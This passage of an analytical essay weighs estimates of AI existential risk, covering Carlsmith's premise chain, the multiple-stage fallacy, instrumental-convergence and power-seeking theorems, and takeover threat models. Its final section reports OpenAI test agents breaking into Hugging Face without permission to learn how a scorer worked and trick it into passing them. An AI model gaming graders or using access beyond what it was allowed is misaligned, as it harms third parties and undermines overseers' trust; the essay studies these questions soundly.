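The superforecasters thought the first three premises, which include that powerful AI is coming and that it will be hard to make safe, were more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplied together, these came to 42% for them and 21% for him. Their total was lower because of the last three premises, about what happens after deployment, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. He gave disempowerment eight times the probability they did, and each of the other two about two and a half times.

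The same step divided respondents to a 2022 survey that Bates reported in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a similar chain. The 14 self-described experts differed substantially from the others only on whether people would manage to correct an AI that was misbehaving badly. The experts put the chance of failure at three in four, while the others put it at about half.

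None of the six premises is about extinction. The last is only that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Anyone estimating the probability of extinction therefore has to add a seventh premise, and the chain objection applies more strongly to that estimate.

### Why the superforecasters' answers do not multiply to 1%

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked for the overall probability. The two results can be consistent, because a different person can give the group's typical answer to each question. Suppose three forecasters consider an event with two steps.

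| Forecaster | Step one | Step two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 4%, yet the median product is 9%, and nobody has contradicted themselves.

Multiplying the median answers can also give a figure that is too high. Twelve people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, reviewed Carlsmith's report for him, and nine of them gave a probability for every premise. The median probabilities for the premises multiply to 9.6%, but the median of the nine overall estimates is 3.5%. A critic who multiplies a group's typical answers may therefore get a figure well above or well below what its typical member believes.

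Some superforecasters may also have given an overall estimate higher than the product of their own answers. The six answers from one of the twelve reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

How the question is asked also matters. In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together, these imply a 2.4% chance. The later deadline could account for the whole difference from 1%, but 0.2%, 1% and 2.4% could each be cited as the superforecasters' estimate.

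### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people should not estimate probabilities this way at all. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he contributed to, illustrates the alleged error with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

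Arbital allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August, and places Silver's mistake in the last two stages. If Trump had already won four times, Silver would have been wrong about him, and Trump would probably win again. Silver certainly knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but people who only imagine a surprising success don't change their minds as much as people who have seen it happen.

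The entry lists other ways this approach can go wrong. There may be more than one route to the outcome, so that some stages aren't needed. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. People also tend to assign middling probabilities to each stage, so anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more. Yudkowsky calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

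Correcting Silver's last two stages still gives the wrong prediction. If their joint probability was 75% and the first four stages stay at 50% each, Trump's chance in August 2015 was 4.7%. That is three times the original estimate, but it still means Trump would probably lose.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this criticism of Carlsmith in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*. He put the overall probability of catastrophe above 77%, using three steps instead of Carlsmith's six. He gave 85% to the relevant systems arriving by 2070, 95% to a premise similar to Carlsmith's about the difficulty of alignment, and 95% to catastrophe if misaligned systems were then deployed. These multiply to about 77%. Soares expected society to respond so incompetently that it could fail to solve even a fairly easy alignment problem, and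 he doubted that people would react adequately to smaller accidents beforehand.

Soares's estimate is so much higher partly because he and Carlsmith disagree about how well people would cope with dangerous AI, not only because he used fewer steps. They would still disagree if each had to give a single number. Spreading Soares's final 95% over Carlsmith's last three premises would require giving each about 98%. Yudkowsky's point is that many people would hesitate to write down 98% three times. But Carlsmith gave one of the three 40%, and nothing suggests that he believed 98% and wrote down a lower number.

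### When splitting is sound

The formula itself is not a fallacy. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

and the same pattern holds for six. If the product comes out wrong, at least one of the probabilities in it was wrong, or the event didn't need all the steps.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps without conditioning each on the earlier ones can greatly understate the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 4.7%. The correct probability that all six happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 27%. It is higher because each step that happens makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, so the chance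 of the next step rises to 75% for the second and 90% by the sixth.

Carlsmith conditioned each premise on all those before it, so he did not treat them as independent. He could still have failed to think through what those conditions imply. His 40% estimate for permanent disempowerment assumes that AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, so he had to consider what else would probably be true of such a world. Its governments might have been slow and its safety methods poor, which would make disempowerment more likely. But the damage might also have frightened governments into acting, which would make disempowerment less likely.

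Avoiding extreme probabilities can lower or raise the final estimate. Someone who thinks each of six steps is 95% likely, but writes 80% to sound modest, lowers the product from 74% to 26%. Someone who thinks each is 10% likely, but writes 30%, raises it from one in a million to about one in 1,400. The philosopher David Thorstad, who also reviewed the report, gave 0.1% to the premise about alignment and 0.5% to disempowerment, and his overall estimate was about one in five million. If he is right, people who avoid extreme probabilities are giving estimates that are far too high.

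*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with 75% confidence, that estimating the probability of something like an AI takeover in stages systematically gives answers that are too low. The direct evidence for this is thin. In Bates's survey, people's overall estimates roughly matched the product of their estimates for the separate steps. Eight of the nine reviewers who gave all six numbers were just as consistent, and Kokotajlo was the exception. They may have multiplied the steps before writing down a total, so this doesn't show that they would have given the same total if nobody had mentioned steps.

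People may also make the opposite mistake. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events, and suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. In ordinary life, one success often makes the next more likely, so people used to connected steps could easily overestimate the chance that a series of independent steps will all succeed.

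Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends splitting an estimate into stages as a general tool. He used it to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. His first version included so many categories of "other" problems that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure, an error he later corrected. He points out that businesses regularly estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the share who pass each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Nobody can measure the stages of an AI takeover the way businesses count visitors. But his broader complaint is fair, because Silver's forecast is one famous failure, and we can't tell from one failure whether a method usually helps.

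Omitted routes to catastrophe are a more serious problem for anyone who uses Carlsmith's 5% as the total risk from AI. Carlsmith said explicitly that he was estimating only the danger from misaligned systems seeking power before 2070, and that there were many other reasons to worry about AI. Eli Lifland, the Samotsvety forecaster, gave 30% for this chain in his review but 35 to 40% for all kinds of existential catastrophe involving AI combined. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* finds that the chance of existential catastrophe is comparable whether or not people lose control of AI. If that is right, a chain that includes only loss of control could miss a large part of the risk.

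### Survival can be a chain too

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had the structure the wrong way round, because he thought humanity needs several things to go right in order to survive. Suppose somebody has to find a way to make powerful AI safe, every leading company has to use it, governments have to stop anyone else from building unsafe systems, and three more conditions have to hold. If each of these six conditions has a 60% chance, the probability of survival is 4.7% and the probability of extinction is 95.3%. Someone who gives middling probabilities to every condition can therefore conclude that extinction is very unlikely or very likely, depending on whether they list the conditions for extinction or for survival.

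This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the number of steps alone makes extinction unlikely, but it doesn't show that the 95.3% figure is right. That depends on whether a single failure is enough to destroy humanity or a single safeguard is enough to save it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, take the second view of the structure, though they are worried about the result. They describe four ways humanity might survive. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau). Humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment). Or people might reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us (oversight). The paper treats these as layers of protection, so humanity dies only if all of them fail. P(doom) is the product of the four chances of failure,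 each calculated assuming the earlier layers have failed.

| View | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

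The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of each layer's chance of failing differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. They put this person's P(doom) between about 24% and 81%, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴, or 32%.

They think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each layer faces its own difficulty. Heavy investment of money and talent in AI makes a technical plateau unlikely. A ban would need worldwide agreement among countries that gain by breaking it. AI systems could come into conflict with people over resources, or over people's attempts to control them. Oversight depends on humans and switches that can fail, and it would have to keep working as the systems grew more powerful. They conclude that P(doom) is at least about 5%. Even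 if there is an 80% chance that a technical plateau or a ban prevents powerful AI, P(doom) is below 5% only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of saving humanity once powerful AI exists.

A sceptic could accept that calculation but give alignment and oversight a 95% chance of success, which lowers P(doom) to 1%. The philosophers clarify what the sceptic must defend, but their arguments that each layer is difficult don't establish that 95% is too high.

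Their 5% also isn't comparable with the estimates for 2070 or 2100, because it covers a few thousand years and counts a loss of human autonomy as doom. The long period matters most for oversight, where survival really is a chain because people have to succeed every year. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 4% by 2070 and 63% over a thousand years. At a constant yearly risk, 0.38% by 2100 becomes about 14% over three thousand years, so a superforecaster who gives the first figure and a philosopher who gives the second could agree on how dangerous AI is in any one year.

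Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that this method tends to give too high an answer because it misses ways of surviving that nobody thought of. For example, many superhuman AI systems might have different goals, with none strong enough to take over while the others resist. He compares this with humanity, where no single person has been able to destroy everyone and large groups find it hard to coordinate on doing so. A chain of premises leading to catastrophe tends to give too low an answer, because it misses other ways catastrophe could happen. Dung therefore treats estimates from survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and estimates from chains like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, and recommends using both.

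Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. In their reply, they compare their list to the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will rarely be something absent from the list. But people know the usual reasons because they have missed many parties, and nobody has comparable experience of surviving powerful AI.

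The two bounds also depend on the probabilities used to calculate them. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are close mainly because both come from multiplying several middling probabilities, so their closeness does not show that the risk is known precisely. With Thorstad's probabilities the lower bound is one in five million, and with Kokotajlo's it is 44%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easily the moderate optimist's figure changes. The most promising way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if people can align it. So if alignment has failed, half of the possible methods of oversight have failed too, and oversight should get a 25% chance of success instead of 50%. This raises P(doom) from 6.25% to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) He then accounts for methods of oversight that depend on a successful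 ban, which raises the figure to 10.4%. But if he instead adds a fifth layer to the original four, for unknown survival stories, and gives it 50%, the risk falls to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each at 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. All of these figures are meant to express ignorance, yet the highest is 27 times the lowest.

Attempts to build one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines an accident that leads governments to cut AI research, but powerful AI arrives anyway, largely by improving itself. The failed ban would have left people with outdated methods of oversight. Forecasters can include this effect in their conditional probabilities only if they think of it.

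### Uncertainty about every step

Bates offers the critics a different argument. Forecasters usually give one number for each step, although they may be unsure of it by a factor of ten or more. He argues that in a chain this uncertainty makes low-risk worlds much more common than people expect, because a low probability reduces the product more than a high one can offset. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step can't raise that result, even at 100%.

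Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to find no sign of alien civilisations. For each step in the chain, a computer picked one of the 42 respondents' answers at random. It then multiplied these answers together and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. Bates treated each result as the level of risk in one possible world.

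When he ignored the uncertainty, the survey implied an 18.7% risk that AGI, if built, would get out of control and cause a catastrophe. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulated worlds and 50% or more in about 5%. His summary figure was 1.6%, the *geometric mean of the odds*, which is calculated by multiplying the odds from all 5,000 worlds together and taking the 5,000th root.

Although the typical world in this simulation has a risk below 18.7%, somebody who doesn't know which world they live in should use the ordinary average. The same is true of someone drawing a ball from an unknown urn. For two equally likely worlds with risks of 0.1% and 30%, the ordinary average is about 15%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives only 2%. Bates's ordinary average was far above 1.6% and close to the 15% estimate of the Future Fund, which ran the competition he was entering.

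Readers raised this in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*. An employee of the FTX Foundation asked whether anything could justify taking a geometric mean over worlds. Another commenter thought it was a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, with a number of exceptions. Bates's worlds come from people's forecasts, which is a partial defence of using it, but the method is very sensitive to extreme answers. For the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report who answered every question, the geometric mean of the odds implied by their six answers corresponds to a probability of 1.3%, which rises to 5.2% if one reviewer, Thorstad, is excluded.

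Mixing the answers also lowers the average risk, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. The simulation breaks that connection by taking each step's answer from a different person. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers together gives an average risk of 11.2% across the nine reviewers. Combining the reviewers' answers at random would halve that average to 5.6%.

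Bates also kept the chain of premises fixed, and he acknowledged that adding obscure steps, such as the universe still existing, could make the answer arbitrarily low. A forecaster should allow for the chance that the chain is wrong or leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Someone who accepts his 1.6%, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the chain is badly wrong and the real risk is 20%, should say 3.4%. Bates didn't consider 1.6% negligible. He wrote that if donating bone marrow to a stranger carried that much risk of killing him, he would have to think very hard about it.

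## Do philosophers show that the key premises are too weak?

A chain of premises also gives too high a probability if people believe one of the premises for bad reasons. Thorstad thinks this has happened with two of Carlsmith's premises, one about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power and the other about deployed systems seeking power. Both usually rest on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means.

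The thesis is plausible at first sight. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the main arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) imagine an AI whose goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, and it would prove nothing once switched off. Thorstad accepts that power is useful in this way, but in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) he argues that this falls far short of showing that AI would disempower humanity.

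### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Thorstad separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

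In a leading 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom moved in a single sentence from the claim that certain goals are useful to agents to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad questioned that step in 2023, in the eighth part of his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, where he finished his discussion of Carlsmith's report.

His main example is a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might compromise on these values now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Even fewer people want to rule the world, partly because they fear failing, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

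The example shows that Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice some of them for power, however useful power would be for the rest. Anyone who predicts that AI will disempower humanity therefore has to explain why the AI would care so little about the harm to people.

The example does not show that AI would have such scruples. Readers trust Thorstad not to rob banks because they know roughly what people are like, and some people still rob banks. Bales and colleagues make a similar point about the argument by philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and seek ethical coherence. Many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without reconsidering their goals in this way, so Bales and colleagues ask why an AI that is both intelligent and dangerous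 should be unlikely.

### Buckets, keys and a cure for cancer

The usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will soon deploy many misaligned systems, and that such systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument works only if AI systems give human disempowerment far too little weight, or want something else so badly that they would accept the harm to humanity in exchange for a feasible amount of it.

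Researchers have documented many smaller failures. Some were cases of reward misspecification, in which designers rewarded a rough substitute for what they wanted. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, rewarded for points in a boat race, steered in circles collecting points and never won. Other failures were cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward was fine but the system learned a goal that failed in new surroundings. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. An agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful cut them down too fast elsewhere and destroyed the forest.

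According to Thorstad, none of these comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs, and many involve very simple systems. He expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and meet more varied situations in training.

Thorstad also tests a well-known thought experiment by Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours in order to test drugs. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot that he calls far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this goal. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused, explaining that its aim would be to save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm". It did not interpret the instruction as one to follow regardless of the harm.

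This is good evidence against stories in which an AI takes a simple instruction too literally, because it shows that chatbots now understand what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do, because a system can predict that people would object to an action and still take it. Thorstad himself notes that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would hardly benefit from announcing its plans. A safe AI and a dangerous one would both refuse a philosopher's request to give everyone tumours, so the refusal does little to distinguish them.

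Thorstad could answer that he isn't trying to prove AI safe, and that the people who predict a catastrophe have to show that AI wouldn't care. The small failures do show that training can produce goals nobody wanted. It is still an open question whether larger failures of this kind are likely in more capable systems, and a few small cases can't settle it.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

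Informal arguments left many people unconvinced, so researchers tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which inspired several others.

Their model contains a finite number of states and an agent that moves between them. Each state gives the agent some reward, and rewards count for less the later they come. The power of a state *s* is

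Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it always made the best choice. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well afterwards under many different goals.

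The theorem compares two moves. Suppose the first leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything the second leads to, and the agent can't reach either set in another way. Then, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the first move as favour the second.

For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off, or walk through a door and settle permanently in room A or room B. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Switching off is best in two of these assignments, and walking through the door is best in four. With 99 rooms behind the door and 100 different rewards, walking through the door is best in 99% of assignments.

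Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this sort tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad has three objections.

He first objects that the theorem doesn't explain why an AI would try to disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would only help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying. "Power" in the theorem also just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. And disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

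In his next objection, he supposes that designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the AI only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. A defender of Turner's argument could accept this, but then adding Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike because it would see that they are much the same. That is surely correct, but it means that we can learn little about what an AI would choose by counting the states each option leads to.

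Finally, Thorstad denies that the share of shuffles that lead to a behaviour is the probability of that behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most shuffles favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, most shuffles of an AI's values would make it avoid shutdown, but that doesn't show that training is likely to produce one of them.

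The last two objections seem right to me only as criticisms of the theorem, not as grounds for confidence in AI.

 A person's upbringing usually makes robbery unattractive, but nobody yet knows how reliably training does the same for AI.

An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), also objects that the theorems assume nothing about what designers want or how they choose rewards, although their choices affect what AI will do. It adds that the theorems treat an AI as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. It also examines a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an AI divides resources among regions of the universe and is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether AI would be indifferent to the region where people live.

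Thorstad draws on *Instrumental Divergence*, in which Gallow asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow found only a few general tendencies, such as leaving less to chance and keeping one's present desires. Bales and colleagues object that nobody builds AI by picking its desires at random from all possible ones. Turner's shuffles have much the same weakness. Neither piece of mathematics covers the goals that real training produces, which are the ones that matter.

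### How much does the argument for danger need?

Thorstad asks his opponents to defend a demanding claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which requires that a *wide range* of agents would be *likely* to go this far. Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, and he put the probability that all his premises are true at about 5%. Someone can hold that view and still think most AI systems will be harmless.

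Suppose companies deploy 100 independently designed systems, each with a 1% chance of wanting power at any cost. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This figure overstates the danger if the systems have similar training, because they would then tend to be safe or dangerous together. A single dangerous system would also have to overcome everybody else, including the other 99 systems. Still, the risk can be considerable even if a claim about typical agents is false.

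Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect AI to pursue goals at all. As Bales and colleagues summarise it, systems that pursue goals competently are very useful for complicated tasks, so people may build them deliberately, or training on such tasks may produce them by accident. Competition would then encourage companies to deploy them without enough care. The researcher Eric Drexler disagrees and thinks people can build advanced AI without such goals.

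Bales and colleagues ask readers to treat the arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". By that standard, the case for power-seeking survives much of Thorstad's criticism, since he mostly shows that nobody has established its conclusion. But two people who find the argument equally plausible could still put the risk at 0.5% and 20%. Bales and colleagues regard the main questions as unsettled. Their survey appeared two years before Thorstad's latest paper, so it isn't a reply to it.

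Thorstad cites a separate paper in which Adam Bales questions a later step in the argument, from an AI gaining a great deal of power to an existential catastrophe. Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of such a catastrophe.

### Can AI improve itself that fast?

Many accounts of AI takeover assume that one system becomes vastly more capable than people. According to the *singularity hypothesis*, this happens once AI can improve AI, because each improved system designs a better one and intelligence grows faster and faster until people are left far behind. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but thinks this kind of growth is very unlikely.

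Thorstad stresses how extreme the growth predicted by the singularity hypothesis would be. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Fast growth often stops. A 1960 model fitted to the growth of the world's population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that the singularity hypothesis should be given a low probability until somebody produces very strong evidence for it.

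He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, $1 billion of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. The number of components on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

But better AI could also do more research, which could offset diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes *d* times as much research as the one before, and multiplies the amount of research AI can do in a given time by *r*. Each doubling then takes *d*/*r* times as long as the last. If *r* is larger than *d*, progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find.

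The chip figures give a rough idea of *d*. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, and the 21st root of 18 is about 1.15, so each doubling needed roughly 15% more research than the last. If AI capability followed the same pattern and each doubling also doubled AI's research output, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. If each doubling raised research output by only 10%, progress would gradually slow down. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the need for experiments or chip factories might slow AI progress however good AI's ideas were.

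*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports Thorstad on the most extreme scenario. Growth can approach infinity in finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly shrinks to zero. This makes such growth harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. But growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, so ruling out Bostrom's curve doesn't rule out very rapid progress.

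Bales and colleagues reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. They agree that the hypothesis needs more evidence, but find it less outlandish than he does. They point out that a 10% improvement in AI might lead to a 10% improvement in people's ability to design AI only after years of trial and error, and that this pattern would need to hold only until AI was far beyond human level. They add that "twice as intelligent" may not mean anything, which is a problem for everyone in the debate. If we can only rank minds from less to more intelligent, no formula that multiplies intelligence makes sense. They think neither side has made "a fully convincing case".

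If Thorstad is right, someone whose P(doom) depends on a sudden leap should lower it. Carlsmith's argument has no premise about a leap, so an estimate based on it would fall less. Bales and colleagues describe two other ways AI could gain power. Cheap copying could produce an enormous number of capable systems that cooperate, or people could hand over control because AI is useful, as when an army lets it fly drones.

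### Weaker arguments against the risk

Thorstad's papers are unusual in attacking the premises in detail. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little academic work that did so and reconstructed three arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews. They judge that all three fall short. (One of the seven philosophers and social scientists, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.)

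Two of the arguments have little to do with how large the risk is. The *distraction argument* holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of that. California's governor, for example, signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Even if the argument were correct, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, not to think it less likely. The *argument from human frailty* holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so we should work on those failings and not on AI takeover. But people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and the danger would be just as large if people were the cause.

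The *checkpoints argument* does bear on the probability. Before AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it run an economy without them, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off. They could prevent the disaster at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023, though, he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

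Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into computer systems and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They think the best time to stop is before building it, but people might not recognise a dangerous system in advance. Competitors also might not agree to stop, and no leading company joined the proposed pause in 2023.

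Their reply is convincing about companies, but it is partly true by definition for superintelligence, which they define as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. The reply also assumes that the system would want to resist. Thorstad asks why it would, and Swoboda and colleagues don't examine his argument about power-seeking. The failure of these popular arguments therefore doesn't defend the premise he attacks.

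### What a missing argument does to the number

Even if Thorstad is right that nobody has properly defended Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the premise could still be true. Mathematicians believed many theorems before anyone proved them. As with the warnings of biased experts, learning that an argument is worthless only returns people to the estimate they had before they heard the argument.

A reader who thought there was a 5% chance that advanced AI would seek power regardless of the consequences, and raised that to 50% after reading about instrumental convergence, should go back to 5%. A reader who started at 0.01% would likewise return to that figure. Thorstad's criticism applies equally to both readers and doesn't show which starting estimate is better.

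In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad says he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because the arguments in them don't support any particular figure. When he calls an argument inconclusive, he wants readers to decide how weak it is. He adds that most of his academic readers have even less confidence than he does in many of the claims he criticises. One journal editor rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems partly because they worried that a critique might lend the theorems legitimacy.

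His estimate of one in five million, from his review of Carlsmith's report, therefore needs more support than these papers provide. They give good reason to distrust anyone who treats AI takeover as the natural result of intelligence plus a goal, but weaker reason to lower an estimate such as Carlsmith's 5%, which already allows for a large chance that the premises are false.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

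In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when hundreds of them, without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into giving them a pass. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised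 it was outside their assignment. Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, adds in a short summary under the same title that other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for login details and shared computing resources. They only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

The investigators relied on data that OpenAI provided and could remove confidential details from. There was so much of it that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They inferred the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not fully reflect what caused the agents' behaviour.

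Even so, the incident counts against Thorstad's use of GPT-4o. He took a chatbot's sensible answer as a sign that AI would recognise and respect limits on its goal, but the agents at OpenAI recognised a limit and ignored it. They also did something close to robbing a bank when they broke into another organisation for things that would help them pass a test. This supports Goal Pursuit, because they sought access and information as means to an end that had nothing to do with power.

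It doesn't show that most AI agents would behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found a way to communicate with each other and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a single internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". However, The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

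The break-in provides less evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Cheating on a test requires far less power than ruling the world, and METR's account of the agents' motives includes no wish to disempower humanity. The same evidence can affect the two claims differently. Suppose, for example, that you are unsure which of three kinds of AI a company has built, and then learn that the AI took part in a similar break-in.

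| Kind of AI | Probability before | Chance that it would take part | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects limits | 80% | 1% | 7.4% |
| Breaks rules for an advantage, but would not disempower humanity | 18% | 50% | 83.3% |
| Would disempower humanity for an advantage | 2% | 50% | 9.3% |

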